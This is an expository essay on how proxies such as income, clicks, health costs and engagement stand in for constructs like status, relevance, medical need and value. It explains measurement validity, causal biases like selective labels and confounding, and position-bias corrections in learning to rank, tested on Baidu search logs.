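# Operationalization errors: how proxies stand in for concepts and invite false causal conclusions

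## How a concept becomes a number, and where causes enter

Operationalization means choosing a recorded quantity, and a rule for computing it, to stand for a concept that nobody can record directly. Psychologists operationalize intelligence as a test score, and economists operationalize poverty as household income below a set line. Automated decision systems also depend on operationalization, because a computer can rank or sort only data. A search engine is meant to put relevant pages first, and a hospital may want software that finds the patients with the greatest medical need. Databases contain clicks and bills but no direct record of relevance or need, so the builders of such systems tend to use clicks and bills instead.

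An operationalization error is a mismatch between a concept and the quantity that replaces it. It is easy to miss because the code can run correctly and the predictions can be accurate while the system sorts people by the wrong thing. It also tends to accompany a mistake about causes, which is to treat the number as though the concept alone had produced it. Clicks depend on a link's position as well as its relevance, and a patient's bills depend partly on whether the patient could get to a doctor. Anyone who ignores these other causes will draw false conclusions about what to do.

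There are usually more ways to measure a concept than it first seems. Krüger and Lischka (2018), in *Machines in the Service of Humankind*, give the example of a social network that has to rank posts by relevance. Its engineers could count comments and other positive reactions, or they could measure how long people spent reading, how many articles people finished before sharing, or how varied a group passed the post on. Given the data, they could compute any of these, but each rests on a different idea of what relevance is. For example, a post that starts a quarrel may collect hundreds of comments from people who never finished reading it.

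### Height and socioeconomic status

Social scientists have long had a vocabulary for this step, and Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought it to computer science. They start with a person's height, which looks like something one simply reads off. Even so, whoever measures it has to settle whether hair and shoes count, and whether standing height is the right quantity for somebody who uses a wheelchair. Then there is error. If h is the true height and ĥ a single reading, the two are linked by

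ĥ = h + ε,

where ε is the error of that reading. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings comes closer and closer to h. Readings from a ruler usually behave this way. The heights that people give on dating websites do not: Toma and colleagues, whose study Jacobs and Wallach cite, found that men and women both add to theirs, and that men do so more often and by more. The average of a thousand such reports is a very steady wrong answer, and it is further off for men than for women.

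Socioeconomic status, a person's social and economic position relative to others, cannot be measured directly, so a researcher has to infer it from things that bear on it, such as income, wealth, education and occupation. The simplest way is to use income alone, which assumes that s = i, where s is status and i is income. A researcher could just as well assume that the relationship is curved, or that income is status plus random noise. Researchers cannot check any of these assumptions against status itself, because no separate record of it exists.

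In this vocabulary, status is the *construct*, the concept we want to know about but cannot record directly, and income is the *proxy*, the recorded quantity that stands in for it. The assumptions that link them make up the *measurement model*, which always exists, even if nobody has written it down. In machine learning, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict is called a *label*, and a label that stands in for a construct is a proxy. If a hospital trains a model to predict patients' bills in order to find patients in need, the bills are both the label and the proxy, and need is the construct.

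Unstated assumptions can cause errors even when a proxy is being recorded. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system calculated a claimant's monthly income over a one-month window that began when the claimant applied. A Human Rights Watch report, which Jacobs and Wallach discuss, gave the example of somebody with a monthly wage of £1,000 who was paid on March 30 and again on April 29. If both payments fell in the same window, the system could add them together, treat the person as earning £2,000 a month and withhold benefit. Both payments were real and the sum was correct, but the calculation relied on the false assumption that a one-month window always holds one month's pay.

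### Is a concept more than its measure?

The idea behind operationalization goes back to the physicist Percy Bridgman. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he held that a concept means nothing beyond the procedure for measuring it: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations." Einstein had shown that physicists had for centuries called distant events simultaneous without asking how anyone would establish this, and Bridgman wanted to spare physics similar surprises. He accepted the awkward consequence that length measured with a rod and length measured by optical sighting are strictly different concepts, even where the numbers agree, because the operations differ.

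Operationalism defines a concept as whatever its measurement procedure measures. This usefully requires researchers to state exactly what they did, but it also makes operationalization errors impossible by definition. If intelligence is whatever a given test measures, the test cannot mismeasure intelligence, and a second test that gives different results is measuring something else.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl gave the standard reply in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They argued that a construct gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a set of lawlike statements that link it to other constructs and to things one can observe. No single measure captures all of it, and any measure can turn out to be a poor one. Their example was temperature, which began as the feeling that some objects are hotter than others. A rising column of mercury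 does not look like hotness, but its readings agreed fairly well with touch, different observers got the same result, and melting points were more consistent when measured with mercury than by touch. The kinetic theory later explained why. So people came to correct their sense of touch by the thermometer, which would make no sense if "hot" had meant only what the hand feels.

This richer view makes a measure harder to check. When a prediction from the network fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment, and the failure alone does not show which. Checking a measure therefore requires a long argument from many pieces of evidence. Most later work on measurement in psychology adopts the view despite this difficulty.

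Mussgnug argues in *AI Operationalism* that machine learning has partly returned to the older position. The main example is a 2015 article in *Nature* by Joshua Blumenstock and colleagues on predicting poverty and wealth from mobile phone records. Blumenstock's team had the call records of nearly all mobile subscribers in Rwanda and telephoned about 900 of them to ask a few questions about possessions, taken from a large household survey. They combined the answers into one wealth score (the weighted sum that captures most of the variation in the answers) and trained a model to predict that score from calling patterns. Averaged by district, the predictions correlated closely with the household survey (0.916). The model's label was a short version of an index of possessions, which is one of many measures of poverty. Yet the article refers throughout to predicting poverty, and neither the text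 nor its long supplement discusses whether possessions are the right measure of deprivation in Rwanda.

Critics, including Jacobs and Wallach, usually say that computer scientists equate a concept with its measure because they have not learned measurement theory. Mussgnug thinks that doing so also serves a strategic purpose. Poverty is a loose cluster of conditions that differs between Berlin and sub-Saharan Africa, and between planning for decades and handing out aid next month. To claim that a prediction is useful for policy, researchers have to argue that its label captures the part of poverty at issue. Calling the label "poverty" makes that argument seem unnecessary, which helps researchers because they often pick the label for convenience.

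The textual evidence for the habit is good, and word limits cannot explain it, because supplements allow plenty of room. The evidence that it is deliberate is weaker, since authors who had never thought about the question would write the same way. Mussgnug also notes that many researchers in the same field keep the concept and its measure apart, and a few follow Bridgman in openly defining the concept by its measure. Pokhriyal and Jacques did this in 2017 when they stated that "poverty" in their article would mean one particular index, which gave readers a definition they could dispute.

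### Reliability and validity

If a construct is more than its measure, we need ways to tell a good measure from a bad one. Jacobs and Wallach group these under two headings. One is *reliability*, or whether similar inputs give similar results. Its most useful form for automated systems is test–retest reliability, which is whether measuring the same unchanged person twice gives about the same number. The Universal Credit calculation would have failed this check, because the same worker on the same wage got a different monthly income depending on the date of the application. A change in the number is not always a fault, however. People shrink a little as they age, and a good measure of height will register it.

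*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the construct people say it captures. Jacobs and Wallach break it into seven aspects, and income as a measure of socioeconomic status can illustrate all of them.

| Kind of validity | The question | Income as a measure of status |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A chief executive comes out above a barista. |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | An artist with a fortune and a small income comes out too low. |
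| Convergent | Does it agree with measures that have already proved sound? | It should roughly match a fuller index that adds wealth, education and occupation. |
| Discriminant | Does it track things that it should have little to do with? | A perfect correlation with gender would be a warning. |
| Predictive | Does it help to predict related facts that played no part in computing it? | Income should help to predict what people buy. |
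| Hypothesis | Does it bear out well-founded beliefs about the construct? | People with low incomes should tend to have worse health, wealthy students aside. |
| Consequential | What happens when somebody acts on it? | A claimant loses benefit because two pay packets fell in one window. |

These aspects of validity are matters of degree, and they overlap. Jacobs and Wallach concede that the line between predictive and hypothesis validity is blurry. Convergent validity can mislead. Two risk scores that both treat arrests as crimes will agree closely, but their agreement is no evidence that either measures crime. Checking discriminant validity exposed a failure in the use of health costs to measure medical need, where the scores followed race in a way that need could not explain.

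Content validity raises a different kind of problem because some constructs have no agreed meaning. Jacobs and Wallach's main example is fairness. Two people who propose different formulas for a fair algorithm may disagree about what fairness requires, even if they seem to disagree about how to measure it. More data will not resolve that disagreement. Jacobs and Wallach want such disputes to be openly treated as disputes about values, partly because the people affected by the system can join an argument about values more easily than one about formulas.

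### Where the choice falls in the building of a system

Operationalization is one of many steps in building a decision system, and logically it comes early. Krüger and Lischka write that a working system contains, besides its algorithms, input and output data, an operationalization of the problem, and some model of how the results will enter into decisions. Krafft and Zweig (2018), in *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* (roughly, how society can probe algorithmic decisions), describe a design process that runs from selecting data sources through choosing an analytical method to displaying the results. Citing an earlier paper by Zweig, Fischer and Lischka, they observe that signs of error in such systems are multiplying. They add that false modelling assumptions can be the cause. A team needs to know what it wants to predict before it has a basis for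 choosing data or a method, so a bad proxy affects every later step. In practice, teams often reverse this order by starting with the outcomes somebody has already recorded and choosing the system's purpose to fit them.

Krafft and Zweig give an example of how the later steps use a label. To build a system that predicts whether offenders will offend again, developers collect information about past offenders and a record of whether each reoffended within, say, two years. A machine-learning method then searches for pieces of information, alone or in combination, that correlate strongly with that record, typically including age and sex. These correlations are enough to sort people by risk, but they don't show what would lower anyone's risk. They are also correlations with whatever was recorded as reoffending, not necessarily with reoffending itself.

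The usual test of a finished model does not catch a bad label either. Developers hold some cases out of training, have the model predict their labels and count how often it is right. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) distinguish a measurement step from a prediction step. In the measurement step, somebody decides how to approximate the construct from what is on record. In the prediction step, a model learns to predict the resulting label. Developers can use held-out cases to check the prediction step but not the measurement step, because the construct is missing from those cases too. Guerdan and colleagues also reviewed published methods for combining human judgment with a model's predictions, and listed five that assume the proxy and the construct are the same.

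Sometimes even the correct label is uncertain. A prediction of reoffending can at least be compared with a later event, but Krafft and Zweig point out that nobody knows which results a Google search should have returned, or in what order, either in general or for a particular user.

### A causal diagram of a decision

Some of these difficulties concern meaning, such as whether possessions are what we mean by wealth. Others concern causes, and for those it helps to draw a *causal diagram*, in which each arrow runs from one variable to another that it directly affects. Guerdan and colleagues drew one for decisions people make with the help of a prediction. A bank's lending decisions can illustrate it.

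The diagram has five variables. X is the recorded features, such as an applicant's income and past debts. Z is the information that never reaches the database, such as what a loan officer learns in conversation. D is the decision to lend or refuse. Y* is the construct, here creditworthiness, and Y is the proxy, here default on the loan. Arrows run from X and Z to D, although only the human part of the decision can use Z. A measurement model maps Y* to Y. People most often forget the arrows from D to Y* and Y, which are needed because decisions change what happens next. The direction between the features and the outcomes varies. Low income may lead to default, but in medicine a disease may cause the entries in a patient's record, so the arrow runs from Y* to X.

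From this drawing Guerdan and colleagues derive five ways in which a label can mislead:

- Outcome measurement error: the proxy differs systematically from the construct. A careful borrower may default after a long illness, and a careless one may have a parent who pays.
- Intervention effects: the decision alters the outcome. A punishing interest rate can push a borrower into default who would have repaid at a lower one.
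- Selective labels: an outcome is on record only for the cases that an earlier decision let through. No bank knows whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.
- Selection bias: features of the applicants steered past decisions, so that some groups are scarce in the data. If officers refused nearly everyone from one district, the bank has little to learn from about that district.
- Confounding: something missing from the records influenced both the decision and the outcome. An officer who hears that an applicant's employer is about to close may refuse the loan, and the closure would also have made default more likely.

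When a decision does not affect the outcome, only outcome measurement error can arise. For example, a model that estimates the nutrients in a meal from a photograph may have bad labels, but its estimates don't change the food. Many laboratory studies of how people work with AI use tasks like this, while most real uses, in courts, hospitals and banks, involve decisions meant to change something.

The coming closure in the last item is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. In an invented example, 100 applicants look identical on paper, but the officers know from interviews that 50 of them are about to lose their jobs. They lend to the other 50, of whom 5 default. A model trained on the bank's records will estimate the risk for such applicants at 10 percent. The bank then drops the interviews and lends to all 100. If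 30 of the 50 who lose their jobs default, along with the same 5 as before, the rate is 35 percent. The model predicted the old records accurately, but those records covered only people whom an officer had already checked. Because the officers never wrote down why they refused applicants, no reweighting of the data can fully repair the estimate.

The bank needed to know a *counterfactual outcome*, meaning what would have happened to the same person under a different action. Which counterfactual outcome matters depends on the decision. A bank, or a judge considering release before trial, grants an opportunity and has to ask what the person would do if given it. A school that offers tutoring provides help and usually has to ask how a pupil would fare without it. In both cases, the records lack the relevant outcome for some people, because they contain only the outcome of the action actually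 taken.

### Three mistakes about causes

The five biases are places where a label can go wrong. People then make recognizable mistakes when they reason from the label, and the simple example of a city sending out road crews shows three of them. The construct is how badly a street needs repair, and the proxy is the number of complaints about potholes. The figures are again invented.

People often overlook causes of a proxy other than the concept it stands for. Suppose two streets have 20 potholes each. Residents of the first report half of the potholes they see, while residents of the second report a tenth, perhaps because they work long hours or expect no answer. The city receives 10 complaints from the first street and 2 from the second, and concludes that the first is five times worse. Collecting complaints for another ten years would make the city more confident in this conclusion without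 correcting it.

A model trained on a proxy can mislead when past decisions have affected that proxy. If a crew visits a busy road every spring, few potholes form there and few people complain. A model trained on complaints will then rate the road as low priority, and if the city stops the visits as a result, the road will decay. The same problem arises in predictions about people. Guerdan and colleagues cite work by Amanda Coston and others on models trained on outcomes that past help had already influenced. These models systematically underestimate the risk for high-risk people who respond best to help. When a system's decisions also shape the data it later learns from, they create a *feedback loop*. Crews go where the complaints were, find potholes there, and add them to next year's data, while streets that no crew visits add nothing.

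People also mistake a prediction for the effect of an action. Suppose a city had perfect counts of potholes and a perfect forecast of how many each street would have next year without repairs. The forecast is 40 new potholes on one street and 20 on another. The first street lies over a leaking pipe, so resurfacing would reduce its total only to 38, while resurfacing the second would reduce its total to 5. The forecast ranks the first street higher, but resurfacing would prevent 2 potholes there and 15 on the second street. A better forecast of what will happen without repairs would not show these effects. To estimate them, the city would have to resurface some streets at random and compare them with the rest, or make strong assumptions about why crews went where they did in the past.

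## Clicks as a measure of relevance in search

In web search, clicks are a proxy for relevance, but they also depend on a result's position on the page. Web search is a good first case because researchers can move a result and measure how its clicks change, which is the kind of experiment the city with the potholes needed. Engineers have a mathematical correction for position that works well in simulations but much less reliably on the logs of a real search engine.

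### What relevance means

In information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in large collections, "relevance" has at least three meanings. A relevant result can be one that matches the topic of the query, one that is useful to the searcher at that moment, or one that an assessor paid by a search company has rated highly. A result often meets one of these definitions but not another. For a woman who wants to renew her passport, a government page about passports matches the topic, but it is no use if she has already read it, if she cannot understand its legal language, or if it lists last year's fee.

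In *Multidimensional Relevance Modeling via Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing* (2014), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues described relevance as an 80-year-old concept and found that researchers still disagreed about what goes into it. In the 1960s, one team suggested 40 variables that affect relevance and another found 38 factors. Zhang and colleagues worked with five: topic, novelty, understandability, scope and reliability. They also describe a long-standing disagreement over whether relevance is an objective relation between a query and a document or a subjective judgment that depends on the reader and can change as a task proceeds. A careful assessor can settle the matter if relevance is objective, but if it is subjective, the assessor has to guess what another reader would find relevant, which may be one reason assessors so often disagree with each other.

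Search engines were first trained to rank results using assessors' ratings. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) explains that these ratings are expensive, impossible to collect in some settings and not always in line with what users prefer. Clicks cost almost nothing, come in enormous numbers and require no extra work. They also come from the person who needs the information, which gives anyone who holds the subjective view of relevance a principled reason to prefer them. But users click on results in a list that the engine has already ordered, and they choose after reading a short summary, before seeing the page.

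### What happens when researchers reorder the results

In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) studied how far clicks follow relevance and how far they follow rank. They asked Cornell students to answer ten questions with Google while a camera tracked their eyes. Five questions asked for a particular page, such as the homepage of Michael Jordan, the statistician, and five asked for a fact, such as the location of the tallest mountain in New York. In the first phase, 34 students used Google as it was. In the second, with 22 other students, a program between the browser and Google showed one group the results in their usual order, another group the top two results swapped, and a third the whole page in reverse. None of the students suspected anything. Separate judges ranked the result summaries by how promising they looked.

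In the first phase, students looked at the first and second summaries about equally often but clicked on the first far more. That alone shows little, because Google usually puts the better result first. The second phase helps to separate the effect of a result's position from the effect of its quality. The table counts the searches in which a student clicked on exactly one of the top two results.

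| Order shown | Summary the judges preferred | Clicked only the first | Clicked only the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | First | 19 | 1 |
| Usual | Second | 5 | 2 |
| Top two swapped | First | 15 | 1 |
| Top two swapped | Second | 10 | 7 |

If clicks depended only on relevance, the better summary would get the click equally often whether it was listed first or second. In the usual order, it got the click 19 times out of 20 when listed first and 2 times out of 7 when listed second. After the swap, the counts were 15 out of 16 and 7 out of 17. Joachims and colleagues call this *trust bias*, meaning that people who have looked at two results still favour the one the engine ranked higher. The counts are small, and each student contributed several searches, so the significance test, which treats the searches as independent, probably overstates how certain the result is.

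*Position bias* is the broader tendency for results to get more clicks the higher they are ranked. Much of it happens because people never look at the lower results. Students who clicked on the first result had looked at the second only 57 percent of the time. Attention dropped again after about the sixth result, where most students would have had to scroll.

Relevance still had a considerable effect on clicks. On the reversed pages, students looked at more summaries, and the average rank of a clicked result moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. They also clicked less often, 0.64 times per search instead of 0.80, and chose less relevant summaries. When Joachims and colleagues considered only clicks on the top five places, the chosen summaries had an average rank of 3.27 in the judges' order on reversed pages, compared with 2.67 on the others. A click is therefore weaker evidence of relevance when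 the page of results is poor.

Later experiments agree that rank matters but differ on how much. *In Google we trust* (2007), by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, largely the same group, concluded that students strongly favored higher positions even when the summaries there were less relevant. When Guan and Cutrell placed the best result low on the page in *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank* (2007), people searched longer and found it less often. In 2016, Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the reordering experiment with 25 students in Hamburg, as reported in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. Google's top result received about 80 percent of first clicks when shown first, about 55 percent when shown second and about 50 percent when shown last on a reversed page. Relevance influenced these students' clicks much more than rank did, although rank had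 more influence on where they looked.

The Hamburg students may be unusually good searchers, since most of them were studying library science or a related field. They also rated the summaries themselves right after each task, so their ratings may partly reflect what they had just clicked. Even in this group, the best result lost more than a third of its first clicks when it moved to the bottom.

Joachims and colleagues proposed reading clicks as comparisons instead of endorsements. If someone skips the second result and clicks on the third, she has probably seen both and preferred the third. These comparisons agreed with the judges 81 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 90 percent between two judges. The accuracy did not change significantly on swapped and reversed pages. However, the rule produces a comparison only when a user passes over a higher result for a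 lower one, so a lone click on the top result, the most common kind, produces none. Later researchers wanted to use every click, so they had to estimate how much rank had contributed to each.

### The position-based click model

The usual estimate relies on a simple assumption, which Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) state formally in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*. A user clicks on a result if she examines it and finds it relevant, and the two probabilities multiply:

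P(click) = P(examined at rank k) × P(relevant)

The first factor depends only on the rank, and the second only on the query and the result. Most corrections start from this position-based model, but there are others. In the cascade model, for example, the user reads from the top, clicks on the first relevant result and leaves.

Suppose result A is at rank 1, where 90 percent of users examine it, and 30 percent of users would find it relevant. Result B is at rank 5, where 20 percent examine it, and 60 percent would find it relevant. In 100 showings, A gets 27 clicks (100 × 0.9 × 0.3) and B gets 12. An engine that only counts clicks will rate A more than twice as relevant as B, although twice as many users would find B relevant. It will leave A at the top, where A will keep collecting clicks, in the same kind of feedback loop that kept road crews returning to the same streets.

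Dividing each count by the probability of examination gives 27 / 0.9 = 30 for A and 12 / 0.2 = 60 for B, which are the percentages of users who would find them relevant. If the engine swaps the two, B will get 54 clicks at rank 1 and A will get 6 at rank 5, raising their total from 39 clicks to 60.

The division works for any numbers. Let C be 1 if a user clicks and 0 if not, and let e be the probability of examination and r the probability of relevance. The average of C is e × r, so the average of C / e is r. In the example, each click on B counts five times because only one in five users looked as far as rank 5, so each one who looked represents five users. Statisticians call this method *inverse propensity weighting*, where the propensity is the probability of examination.

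Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, draw the causal diagram behind the weighting. The features of a query and a page affect relevance. They also affect rank, because the engine uses them to order the results, and rank affects whether a user examines a result. The features therefore confound examination and relevance, which both affect clicks. The weighting cancels the effect of rank on examination and so estimates a counterfactual outcome, whether a user would have clicked on a result if she had examined it.

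The method makes scores noisier. With 100 showings, chance alone would typically move A's score by about 5 points and B's by about 16, since every accidental click on B counts five times. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, warns that with little data this can produce a ranking worse than the one already in use. Engineers therefore often set a minimum for the examination probability used in the correction. Hager and colleagues used 0.1, so a result with a 5 percent chance of being examined gets only half the correction it needs.

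Engineers also need to estimate the examination probabilities, and they may not be able to do so from clicks alone. B's 12 clicks fit an examination rate of 20 percent and a relevance of 60 percent, but they fit an examination rate of 60 percent and a relevance of 20 percent equally well, and in that case B is worse than A. Engineers can distinguish these cases by showing the same result at different ranks. If B gets 54 clicks at rank 1 and 12 at rank 5, then users examine rank 1 four and a half times as often. This ratio is enough to order the results, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the order unchanged. Deliberately shuffling results gives the most reliable ratios, but it also gives some users worse pages, so researchers often search old logs for results that happened to appear at several ranks.

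Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis object that existing methods report a single best value for each probability even where the clicks are consistent with a wide range of values. Their model gives a spread of values instead. They concede that the spread is only a rough guide, since their training procedure could in theory shrink it to a single point even if the data don't justify it.

### Where the correction fails

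*A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (Gong, Ai and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions that the weighting requires. Every result must have some chance of being examined, those probabilities must be correct, clicks on examined results must reflect relevance, and no unrecorded factor may influence both examination and relevance. Real searches can violate each of these conditions.

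Users' trust in rank violates the third assumption. Of the 90 users who examine A, 27 find it relevant. If another 18 click on it only because it came first, A gets 45 clicks and a corrected score of 50 instead of 30. Dividing by the examination probability cannot remove the extra 18 clicks, because those users did examine the result. Gong and colleagues simulated clicks with both position bias and trust bias on a public set of rated search results from Yahoo. Their method, which treats the two biases separately, scored 0.740 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, compared with 0.715 for a standard position correction. Because they built the trust bias into the simulation, the result shows that their method can remove trust bias of a known form, but not how much trust bias real users have.

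People also leave good results unclicked. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) studied searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine. Among searches with at least one click, about two thirds had exactly one and 1.2 percent had more than two. A user who finds her answer on the first relevant page has no reason to open the second, and the position-based model then counts the missing click against the second page.

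Yu and colleagues sorted one-click searches by the rank of the clicked result and trained a separate model on each group. The models trained on clicks at ranks 1 and 4 did clearly better than those trained on clicks at ranks 2 and 3, even though there was much less data for rank 4. They attribute this to phone screens, which typically fit three results. Someone who scrolls to the fourth result has probably rejected the first three, whereas someone who clicks on the second may have thought the first was fine too.

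Estimates of the examination probabilities can be wrong because the engine ranks results by its own estimate of relevance. Suppose that the average result at rank 1 is relevant to 60 percent of users and the average result at rank 5 to 20 percent, with the same examination rates as before. Click rates will then be 54 percent at rank 1 and 4 percent at rank 5. An engineer who attributes the whole drop to examination will conclude that users look at rank 1 thirteen and a half times as often as rank 5, when the true figure is four and a half. Clicks at rank 5 will therefore get three times the weight they should. A result there that is relevant to only 15 percent of users gets 3 clicks and a corrected score of 45, ahead of A's 30.

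Comparing the same page at two ranks avoids this only if the page moved for reasons unrelated to its relevance. If a search engine lifts a page about storms to the top on the day of a storm, the extra clicks come partly from the new rank and partly from greater interest in storms. Hager and colleagues suspect that much of the movement in Baidu's logs is also tied to relevance.

In *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank*, Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026) try to remove the confounding with a technique from econometrics. They first train a model to predict each result's old rank from its recorded features. The part of the rank that the model fails to predict reflects other influences, such as random variation or personalization. They multiply this leftover part by the features and feed the product into a second model that predicts clicks. When they rank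 new results, they set the leftover part to zero. The method requires the leftover part to vary more for some kinds of result, such as those for rare queries, than for others, and they confirmed that it does on three public benchmark sets. The method also requires the recorded features to be unrelated to whatever else drives clicks, which they defend by arguing that the features exist before anyone sees the page.

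Finally, users differ in how they read the page. Niu and colleagues imagine a query that only one person types. This person examines second-ranked results 50 percent of the time, while the average user examines them 40 percent of the time. If a second-ranked result is 60 percent relevant, it gets 30 clicks per 100 showings from this person, and dividing by the average of 0.4 gives an estimated relevance of 75 percent instead of 60. The error arises only when people also differ in what they search for. If everyone typed the same mix of queries, the average would be correct. Niu and colleagues fix this by averaging over the people who type each query. They still assume that everyone who types a query would agree on which results are relevant, which is a large assumption if relevance is subjective.

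### The Baidu logs

For years researchers tested these corrections mostly on simulated clicks, which they generated from the same kind of model that the correction assumes. In 2022 Zou and colleagues released real click data from more than 1.2 billion Baidu searches, along with separate expert ratings for about 7,000 queries. They reported that four well-known corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks. Hager and colleagues had reason to check this finding, because a random order of the rated results scored higher than every model in the original comparison, and over 20 percent of the documents were placeholders with no real content.

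They cleaned the data, trained new models and measured how well each model predicted clicks and how well it ranked results by the experts' ratings, which run from 0 to 4. The ranking measure adds up the ratings of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower places. The figures below are for models that represented queries and pages with the language model Hager and colleagues had trained themselves.

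| How the ranking was made | Error in predicting clicks (lower is better) | Score on expert ratings (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.944 | 6.69 |
| Raw clicks | 0.221 | 7.55 |
| Clicks with inverse propensity weighting | 0.214 | 7.44 |
| Clicks, with examination and relevance estimated together | 0.213 | 7.64 |
| Raw clicks, with results compared within each list | – | 8.23 |
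| BM25, a word-matching formula that uses no clicks | – | 9.54 |

Correcting for position made the models better at predicting clicks but did little to bring their rankings closer to what experts would want, and inverse propensity weighting made the rankings slightly worse. Comparing the results in a list with each other helped far more than any correction. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores a page by how well its words match the query, ranked results better without any tuning than every model that Hager and colleagues trained on clicks. It even beat models that received the BM25 score as an input, so training on clicks had led them to rank pages worse than that score alone would have.

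Hager and colleagues considered several explanations. User behaviour may be more complicated than the position-based model allows. Experts may also value different things from users, who have a particular need and may already have made several searches. A lack of position bias does not explain the result, since four ways of estimating the bias gave similar, steep curves.

Another explanation is selective labels. The models learned only from results that Baidu had placed in the top ten, while experts also rated pages from among the top thousand candidates. Nearly every page in a top ten presumably matches the words of the query, so matching does little to predict which one gets the click. Among a thousand candidates, matching separates good pages from bad ones. This would explain why BM25 did so well and why click-trained models made little use of it. Weighting cannot fix the problem, because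 users had no chance to examine pages that Baidu never showed. The data do not allow a clean test of this explanation against a real disagreement between users and experts, since only 13 percent of the rated queries also appear in the click data that Hager and colleagues used for this comparison.

Later work has weakened this result but not overturned it. Yu and colleagues, two of whom work at Baidu, used a different part of the data and a richer set of inputs, including a relevance score from a language model that a competition team had already trained. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, raw clicks now beat BM25 by 0.495 to 0.477, so BM25's earlier success depended on the set-up. Inverse propensity weighting by position still did not beat raw clicks, scoring 0.493. Yu and colleagues reached 0.502 by also giving less weight to searches that probably contained many good results without a click,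 a small gain that came mostly on rare queries. The worst method in their comparison, at 0.409, treats unclicked results near the top as probably irrelevant. Its low score also casts some doubt on the older idea that users reject the results they skip.

Islam and colleagues report much larger gains on the Baidu data. Their method scored 0.553, compared with 0.415 for the same kind of model without correction and 0.532 for an older correction that estimates examination and relevance together. If these figures hold up, removing the influence of position can bring clicks much closer to expert judgment. There are two reasons for caution. Their uncorrected model did much worse than the one Yu and colleagues trained on raw clicks, although differences in data and inputs rule out a direct comparison. They also used expert ratings to choose the settings of every model in this test, which a search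 engine with only clicks could not do. When they chose settings from clicks alone, on benchmark sets with simulated clicks, their method still performed better in nearly every comparison, but they did not report that test for Baidu.

None of these studies can show whether users and experts want different things, because they score every method against expert ratings. Hager and colleagues ask for a data set with both clicks and expert ratings for the same queries, which would let researchers examine the results where clicks and ratings disagree.

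## Engagement as a measure of what people value in feeds

Social media companies rank posts mainly by predicted engagement, the chance that a user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching. Engagement stands in for what people value, much as clicks stand in for relevance in search. But feed users don't type a query, so outside experts have little basis for saying which posts should come first, and the best available check is to ask the users. In feeds, the preferences people show by their choices, which economists call *revealed preferences*, often differ from the ones they report, called *stated preferences*.

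### How platforms rank a feed

When a user opens X, formerly Twitter, the software gathers recent posts from accounts she follows and from some she does not. For each post, a model predicts how likely she is to take each of a range of actions. The ranking formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

X published its working weights in August 2026. The table lists the main ones, as reported in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) and *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (roughly, "copying a link is worth 40 likes"; Antipov, 2026).

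| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copies the link to share it | 20 |
| Replies, quotes the post or sends it privately | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 |
| Reposts | 1 |
| Likes | 0.5 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 |
| Taps "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 |

In an invented example, a user has a 12 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1 percent chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.11. The same user has a 4 percent chance of liking a post that insults her political party, a 6 percent chance of replying and a 0.02 percent chance of reporting it. The insult scores 0.02 + 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.27, so it appears above the photo.

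After X released the weights, some people concluded that one report would cancel 468 likes. X's engineers then clarified, as Antipov describes, that the weights apply to the chance that a particular viewer will take an action, not to a count of past actions. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so reports would have almost no influence on the score without a large weight.

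### From an action to a value

Treating an engagement score as a measure of what people value assumes that people act on what they value, that their actions reflect that value, and that more of an action means more value. Each assumption is true some of the time.

People also act on what annoys or alarms them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gathers public evidence and the views of staff from seven platforms. It quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content." Passive signals may be especially misleading. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, a feed that rewards pausing over a post will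 fill with trashy content that people can't help staring at but would never share.

Even when someone acts on what she values, the record may not show what that was. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a user who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys. She may like the awards, the artist or the dress, and the best posts to show her next would differ in each case. Other factors also influence whether she likes the post, including its place in the feed. In addition, a small share of users often produces most of the engagement.

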